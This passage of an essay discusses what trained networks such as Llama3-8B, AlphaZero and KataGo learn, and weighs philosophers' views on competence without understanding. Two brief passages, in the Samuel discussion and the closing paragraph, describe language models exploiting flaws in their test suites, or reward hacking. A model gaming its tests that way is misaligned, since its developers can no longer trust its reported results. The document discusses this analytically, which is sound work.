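The models combined many simple rules, most of them located in single *neurons*, the units that make up a layer. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more probable. Suppose a second neuron does the same for numbers that end in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third. Together the neurons raise the probability of 158 the most, although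 no single neuron calculates the answer.

About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each arithmetic operation, and the researchers could match 91 per cent of these neurons to a recognisable rule. Switching off all the neurons that matched one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems where that rule applied. For any particular problem, switching off the neurons whose rules applied to it lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other neurons. In a model with public snapshots of its training, accuracy depended on such rules at every stage the researchers examined, so the rules had not replaced an earlier general method.

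The way these models tokenize numbers probably encourages this. Llama3-8B represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't separate the digits that a column-by-column method needs. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that processes one digit at a time might learn differently. The result also concerns answers given immediately, whereas a model that writes out its working can use a procedure that no single pass through the network carries out.

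### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues found a more striking gap between prediction and general knowledge in physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an r² above 0.9999, even in solar systems it had not seen.

They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. If the model had been using this law to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit them found a different nonsensical law for each of five sets of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),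 which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

When a model trained on prediction learns only surface patterns, the cause may be the model's design more than the prediction task. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. At the start of training, such a model treats neighbouring intervals as no more related than distant ones. The model learned only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it could not work out a force that depends on distance.

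Liu and colleagues gave the model ordinary numbers instead of tokens, added noise to its training examples so that small errors would not build up, and limited how many past positions it could see. When it could see many past positions, the model fitted an ellipse to the planet's path and continued it, much as Kepler described orbits. When it could see only the most recent ones, it developed an internal representation of the gravitational force.

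The short history helps because, over a small time step, Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from its current and previous positions. The model has too few points to fit a whole ellipse, so it has to learn how the planet accelerates. This problem was easier than the original, with idealised orbits around a fixed sun of constant mass. The designers' choices also pointed the model towards the right kind of law. But the model still learned by predicting what comes next, so prediction itself does not prevent a network from learning about forces.

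### How a general rule can replace memorised answers

A network's method can also change during training. In 2021, researchers described small networks that learned their training examples perfectly but did badly on new ones, and then, after much more training, suddenly did well on the new ones too. The researchers called this *grokking*. It is puzzling because the networks already got every training example right, so further training seemed to have nothing left to correct.

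Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain it as a competition between two *circuits*, or mechanisms inside the network. One memorises the training examples, and the other carries out a general rule. The explanation depends on *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights like the one in AlphaGo Zero's loss, and has four steps:

1. The memorising circuit is quicker to learn, so the network soon gets every training example right but fails on new ones.
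2. The prediction error keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in its right answers. Greater confidence usually takes larger weights, which the penalty discourages.
3. The general circuit is more *efficient*, meaning that it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one.
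4. As the general circuit takes over, accuracy on new examples rises.

The number of training examples determines which circuit is more efficient. If the general circuit has a fixed penalty of 50 units and the memorising circuit has a penalty of 0.1 units per example, the two are equal at 500 examples. With 2,000 examples, the memorising circuit's penalty is 200 units, so the general circuit is more efficient. Memorising is more efficient with 200 examples, when its penalty is only 20 units. Doubling the penalty rate doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the crossover stays at 500 examples.

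Varma and colleagues used this account to predict two effects that nobody had reported, and then found both. If a network that has learned the general rule continues training on a much smaller set of examples, it goes back to memorising and fails on new ones. Near the crossover point, a network can end up with a mixture of the two circuits, and one such network levelled off at 83 per cent accuracy on new examples. Predicting these effects in advance is much stronger evidence for the account than explaining them afterwards would have been.

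These networks were small and were trained on the same few examples many times, whereas a language model is trained on much of its text only once or a few times. That may be one reason Nikankin and colleagues did not see a general method replace the rules of thumb in arithmetic. Another may be that rules such as "the result is between 150 and 180" already work on new sums, so a general procedure would improve on them less than on pure memorization. Short sums are also a tiny part of ordinary text, so replacing a method that mostly works would barely lower the model's average loss.

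### A skill that appears and then fades

A network does not always end up using the general method. *In-context learning* is the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh et al., 2025) studies small transformers that acquired this ability and then lost it as training continued.

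Suppose a model sees drawings of several symbols with their labels and then has to label another drawing. It can find the matching symbol in the prompt and copy its label, which also works for symbols it never saw in training. Or it can remember from training which label belongs to the symbol and use the prompt only to check which labels are available. The models learned the first method sooner, but the second eventually replaced it.

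The two methods also helped each other, because they shared parts of the network. In-context learning could not develop quickly until the slower method had begun to build those shared parts. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". When they changed the training data so that the drawing to be labelled also appeared among the examples in the prompt, the slower method lost its long-term advantage and in-context learning persisted. Someone who tested the original models only once during training could have concluded either that they had the ability or that they lacked it, depending on when the test took place.

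### Do the two kinds of training leave different kinds of knowledge?

Jenner and colleagues explain that the Leela network they studied did not generate its own training games. It learned by predicting the search results of an earlier network, so its look-ahead is also a product of prediction, though the moves it learned to predict came from a search. This makes it harder to conclude from the results above that self-play teaches networks to calculate while prediction teaches them a patchwork of rules.

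Leela's network and the orbit model from Vafa and colleagues are both transformers with about 109 million weights that learned by prediction. Leela's network receives the whole board, and its designers built in information about which squares a piece can reach from which others. It also has to match the choices of a search, which it can hardly do in a sharp position without taking later moves into account. The orbit model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it could predict orbits very well without calculating forces. These differences in input and training target could explain the contrast without reference to self-play.

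Both kinds of system also contain both kinds of knowledge. Leela's network looks ahead, but a habit of safe play sometimes overrides the result, and Go programs trained by self-play misjudge large rings of stones. The Othello models learned only from game records, yet they form an internal representation of the board that affects their moves. What a network retains seems to depend largely on which distinctions its training target requires. A model needs to track only part of the board to list the legal moves in Othello, but it needs to know what will happen next to match a chess search.

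Self-play may still make a difference through the data it produces, because the search corrects the program's own mistakes and most human text contains no such corrections. Comparing a chess network with a language model cannot isolate this effect, because the two also differ in architecture, task and size. Size alone does not guarantee a general method, since Nikankin and colleagues found rules of thumb in a model with 70 billion weights as well as in much smaller ones.

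A fairer test would be to train identical networks on the same chess positions, one to predict human moves, one to predict an engine's evaluations, and one to predict the results of its own search, and then apply the same interventions to all three. The networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations would be a good starting point. Jenner and colleagues note that the strongest of them resembles Leela's network in design and playing strength, and that it may also have learned to look ahead.

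## Is competence without understanding the right description?

"Competence without understanding" combines the claim that a system succeeds at a task with the claim that it does so without understanding. AlphaZero's results settle the first claim for chess, but the second is harder to settle. An older objection is that the skill doesn't belong to the system at all, because a person wrote the program.

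### Is the skill really the programmer's?

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She still thought it could produce results that people didn't know beforehand. In the same notes she suggested inventing mathematical laws and using the engine to deduce results that nobody would otherwise have thought of, though she expected little practical use from this.

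In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He thought people denied that machines could do this because they assumed that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. Anyone who has read the rules of chess and still plays badly is a counterexample. Turing admitted that surprise alone would not convince a critic, who could credit it to the mind of the person surprised.

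His better reply concerns machines that learn. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. The programmer writes fixed rules for learning, and those rules change other, temporary rules that govern what the machine does. "Whatever we know how to order it to perform" then describes the learning procedure but not the resulting behaviour.

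Arthur Samuel of IBM built such a machine to play checkers (draughts) and described it in 1959. He supplied the rules, a method of looking ahead, a count of the pieces, and 38 other hand-made measures of a position. The program chose 16 of these 38 measures at a time and learned how much weight to give each. It compared its score for a position with the score it reached by looking further ahead, then adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. After 13 or 14 games of one series, it had reversed the signs of many measures, so that some features it had first counted as strengths now counted as weaknesses, or the reverse. Samuel reported that a program of this kind could learn to play better than its author in eight to ten hours of machine time. But in 1965 the world champion won all four games he played against it by mail.

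The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used these checkers programs to dispute the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He argued that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations. The programs could consider only a fixed list of factors, but they weighted those factors in original ways, and people who had played them found their tactics original too.

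Samuel disagreed, even though his own program had outplayed him. He replied in the same journal, *Science*, four months later, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of the reply. He wrote that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified.

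Wiener was right about skill. Samuel could not have put the winning moves into the program, because he could not find them himself. But Samuel's reply was mostly about intentions, and his program supports him on that point. He set the sign of the piece count by hand, and noted that reversing it would make the program learn to play "give-away" checkers better and better. The program had no way to evaluate that choice between the two games.

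Reward hacking makes Samuel's position on intentions harder to defend. When a language model learns to exploit a flaw in a test suite, its behavior follows from rules its developers specified exactly. In Samuel's terms, the model's aim derives from theirs, but they would reject it. His claim remains true only in a sense that gives the developers no control over what the model does.

### Deutsch's test

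The physicist David Deutsch defends a stricter version of the objection, which the podcast episode *Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge* calls the "two sources hypothesis". It holds that natural selection and human minds are the only known sources of knowledge. Its test case is a robot whose program "evolves" a way of walking through simulated mutation and selection. Deutsch thinks the knowledge of how to walk may have come from the programmer, who chose the robot's basic movements and the measure of success with walking in mind.

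*AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* describes Deutsch's proposed experiment of feeding the evolution program random numbers. He expects the robot to fail unless the programmer's own ingenuity has leaked in, and accepts that success would overturn his assumptions.

AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, comes close to passing this test. Some of its competence certainly comes from its designers' ingenuity, but almost the same design learned chess, so the design can't contain the knowledge specific to Go. The rules contain that knowledge only as consequences that someone still has to work out, which was Turing's point.

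The contribution of AlphaZero's designers was also much less specific than Samuel's. Samuel had tried to score positions without the usual concepts of checkers, but none of his attempts worked. He wanted the program to invent its own measures but knew of no satisfactory way to achieve this. AlphaZero's network forms its own internal features during training, and researchers who probed it later found king safety and threats among them.

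Deutsch has a second argument, which the success of self-taught players does not refute. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he reserves "thinking" for processes that can create explanations, and writes that all computer programs to date "have no idea what they are doing or why". A chess engine plays well because it considers only lines of play that lead to a fixed goal. Unlike AlphaZero, a thinking player could also decide mid-game to try the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or could invent a new game. But this argument is about understanding and goals, and it is compatible with AlphaZero's knowledge of chess being its own.

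### Learning as selection

Deutsch accepts natural selection as a source of knowledge, so training may be a source of the same kind. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge, from the evolution of an eye to a scientific discovery, depends on a process that produces variations, consistently selects among them, and preserves the ones selected.

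Campbell called a variation "blind" if it is produced without advance knowledge of whether it will succeed. Blind variations need not all be equally likely. If good attempts come up more often than they would by chance, the system is using knowledge it gained earlier, which Campbell traced to previous rounds of variation and selection.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems fits this account well. A model writes sixteen answers before the verifier scores any of them, and training then makes the successful ones more probable. The model's attempts are far better than random strings of tokens because it has learned from text people had already selected. Campbell also allowed for internal substitutes for real trials, as when an animal looks at a gap instead of jumping into it. AlphaZero's search works like this, since it tries moves it never plays and rejects most of them based on a forecast.

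The psychologist B. F. Skinner extended the idea to behaviour in *Selection by Consequences* (1981). He described selection at three levels. Natural selection acts on a species, reinforcement on an individual's behaviour, and a third kind of selection on a culture's practices. At each level, past consequences explain what looks like purpose. A rat presses a lever because pressing has led to food, and on Skinner's account, saying that the rat has the idea of food in mind adds nothing to the explanation.

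All three levels have rough counterparts in a reasoning model. Its training text records what cultures have kept, reinforcement selects among its own outputs, and its developers choose which architectures to carry over to the next model. Turing had already compared this last process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

#### Where the analogy breaks down

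Evolution needs a population whose members reproduce at different rates, but a network in training is usually a single set of weights. The competing strategies are possible outputs of that one network, though their probabilities can follow the replicator equation as if they were shares of a population. Because the strategies share weights, strengthening one can also change another, whereas an animal's reproductive success doesn't alter its rivals' genes.

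The larger difference is in how the weights change. Campbell's definition of blindness excludes trials that use the direction of the previous trial's error to correct it, and gradient descent uses that direction. If a mutation randomly changes all the weights in a network with 20 million of them, about the size of AlphaZero's, typically only about 1/4,500 of the change (one divided by the square root of 20 million) lies along the direction that most reduces the measured error, and half of all mutations point the wrong way. A gradient step of the same length lies entirely along that direction.

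Turing noticed the equivalent difference in 1950. He wrote that an experimenter "is not restricted to random mutations", because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will correct it. Gradient descent automates part of this. It calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, but it doesn't determine whether the error was worth correcting.

A system trained by reinforcement therefore tries things blindly, but the changes it makes afterwards are directed. Samuel's program combined both kinds of process. During a game, one copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights in the direction its errors indicated. Between games, a neutral part of the program compared Alpha with a second copy, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during the game. If Alpha did better, the program copied Alpha's scoring system to Beta. If Alpha failed too often, usually three times,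 the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero, an arbitrary change that might get it out of a dead end. The process between games resembles Campbell's, with a population of two.

Next-token prediction fits his scheme worst, because the text supplies the right answer without any trial. This is closer to instruction than to selection, unless the people who wrote and edited the text count as the selectors.

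Turing also explained why a teacher would want both. If rewards and punishments are the only means of communication, he argued, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows. In the run that Zhang, Lu and colleagues described, a model made about 470,000 attempts at mathematics problems. If each reward reports only right or wrong, together they carry at most 470,000 bits, or 59 kilobytes, about as much as 10,000 words of plain text. Turing wanted an additional, "unemotional" channel, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders. Training a model to predict trillions of tokens now provides such a channel, on a scale that he did not consider.

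#### What selection leaves out

Skinner's account is incomplete. A program that learned to run to the right and one that learned to look for the coin would have the same history of rewards, so that history cannot explain why only the second succeeds when the coin moves. The explanation has to refer to what is inside the network, which Skinner wanted to avoid.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that knowledge grows through conjecture and the elimination of error, in amoebas as in scientists. An amoeba may die with its mistaken "hypothesis", but a scientist can state a theory, look for its faults and discard it before acting on it. AlphaZero's search also eliminates mistakes before acting when it rejects a losing move. A language model does something similar in words when it writes "Wait", checks its working and corrects its answer.

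Deutsch builds on Popper but would not count either case as thinking. He thinks goals are ideas, and that a thinker must be able to criticise and replace them. In his view, training to a testable objective puts that objective beyond criticism, so developers who want a thinking program will have to give up the method. He also maintains that choosing among existing guesses cannot produce new ones. The mathematical results of 2026 count against this claim if it is applied to proofs, because the models produced arguments that no one had written down. The results do not count against his claim about goals, because people chose nearly all the problems and a proof had to meet a fixed standard.

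### Dennett's inversion

The phrase "competence without comprehension" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who developed it at length in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). He cites a nineteenth-century critic of Darwin, Robert Beverley, who thought it absurd that anything could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett replies that this is what Darwin's theory claims, and that it is true. Natural selection built eyes and wings without understanding optics or flight. Dennett finds the same idea in Turing's work. "Computer" was once a job title for people who understood arithmetic, and Turing showed that a machine could do their work by following simple steps without knowing what arithmetic is.

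Dennett argues that competence comes before understanding, reversing the ordinary assumption that understanding produces competence. If understanding always required a part that already understood, one would have to explain that part by another inside it, and so on forever. Some parts must therefore be simple enough to do their jobs with no understanding at all. He concludes that understanding consists of many competences working together and comes in degrees.

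One of his examples is the lift. Human operators once followed rules about where to stop and how many passengers to take, and could understand the reasons for them. An automatic controller follows much the same rules. Its programmers may write the reasons as comments next to the code, but the version that runs in the lift does not include them. The reasons explain why the controller works as it does, even though nothing in it represents them.

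"Competence without understanding" is a good description of how AlphaZero was trained, because nothing in the training loop had to understand chess. Whether the trained network understands anything is a separate question, and the comparison with a lift is a poor guide to it. Leela's network looks ahead to a later move when choosing its next one, and the Othello models track the state of the board without ever being shown one. A system that represents the consequences of its actions and uses them to decide what to do has part of what people mean by understanding.

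Dennett could accept most of this objection, because his theory allows partial comprehension. In earlier books he ranked creatures by how they test their options. "Darwinian" creatures are born with fixed behaviour and survive or die depending on how well it works. "Skinnerian" creatures try things and repeat what is rewarded. "Popperian" creatures first try out actions in an internal model, and "Gregorian" creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools from their culture, above all words. Michie's matchboxes are Skinnerian. AlphaZero, which tests moves in its search, has the main Popperian ability within a single game. A language model that reasons in words uses tools that other people made, much as the cultural-technology view holds, but it also applies them to new problems.

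The ranking shows why "without" is too strong for some of these systems, but not that they understand as people do. The Othello models mostly failed to use their internal board in new tasks, and KataGo still estimates a high chance of winning while an opponent surrounds its ring of stones. A person who could foresee a forced mate would normally be able to explain it, notice the same idea in another position and say what the game is for. We call all of these abilities "understanding" because people usually have them together, but a trained network can have some without the others.

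Deutsch and Dennett disagree most sharply about what would close the gap between competence and understanding. Dennett thinks that enough competences, properly organised, amount to comprehension. Deutsch writes that giving a program more and more predetermined functions will not produce general intelligence, because a thinking program needs the freedom to choose its own ideas and standards. The progress of language models since 2019 supports Dennett's view of how far accumulated competence can go. It is less informative about the freedom Deutsch describes, which developers mostly try to keep out of their products.

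### What a success or a failure shows

Judging any of these claims requires inferring what a system can do from what it did on a test. Linguists have a distinction that helps, though they don't use "competence" to mean reliable success. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined a speaker's *competence* as knowledge of the language and *performance* as its actual use, which also depends on memory, attention and chance errors. Most English speakers stumble over "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" because they run short of memory, even though they know the grammar. With a pencil and some time, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died.

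The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). A machine may fail where a person succeeds because the two worked under different conditions, not because the machine lacks the ability. Image classifiers, for example, confidently label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects. A person would say that the pattern looks a bit like the object but isn't one, but the classifier has no way to give that answer. When researchers asked people to guess which label a machine had chosen for such images, people guessed correctly more often than chance would predict. Firestone recommends fairer comparisons, which can be made by putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

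Success calls for the same caution, because a correct answer may come from a shortcut, as with the network that recognised hospitals instead of pneumonia. A high score alone shows only that some method works under the conditions of the test.

A defender of a system can use the distinction between competence and performance to excuse any failure, by supposing that the ability is there and something prevented its use. That claim is testable only if it names the obstacle and someone can remove it without teaching the system anything about the task. The opening word "Alright" made a base model more accurate without teaching it any mathematics, so some of the earlier failures were failures of performance. By the same test, lack of thinking time explains at most a small part of KataGo's blindness to rings, because the attacker still won most games when KataGo searched over two thousand times as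 much.

In a network, it is often unclear whether something belongs to competence or performance. Chomsky could treat memory as separate from grammar, but a network's weights store both what it has learned and how it tends to use it. The dispute over whether reinforcement gives language models new abilities is partly about this distinction. If a base model can do every step of a proof but almost never chooses them in the right order, one researcher will call this a performance failure and another will say the model lacks knowledge. Counting successes cannot settle the disagreement, because both researchers accept the same counts.

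### Where the views make different predictions

The two views suggest different remedies for KataGo's weakness against ring attacks. If a program's knowledge is always its author's, the weakness should last until a person works out what is missing and builds it in. If learning is selection, a league of varied opponents that happened to produce ring attacks would be enough to fix it without anyone working out what is missing, but no amount of ordinary self-play would help without those attacks. KataGo gained only narrow protection from practice on known rings, as a selectionist would expect, but nobody has tested the league.

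Dennett's account implies that KataGo should improve by gaining particular competences, such as tracking whether distant stones belong to one group, rather than a single missing ingredient called understanding. Each competence should protect it against one family of attacks while leaving it open to others. Someone who thinks understanding is all or nothing would expect a program that understood what a living group is to resist all of these attacks at once. The distinction between competence and performance adds another possibility, that the program may already have the knowledge and need only better conditions to use it. The results of giving KataGo more search make that unlikely for rings.

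Deutsch's prediction about goals needs a different test. He expects that no system trained to meet a fixed objective will criticise that objective and adopt a better one for reasons of its own. A clear counterexample would be a system that was rewarded only for winning at chess but sometimes gave up a game it was winning because it had found a more interesting one. A model that cheats on its tests doesn't count, since it pursues the score more single-mindedly than its developers wanted.
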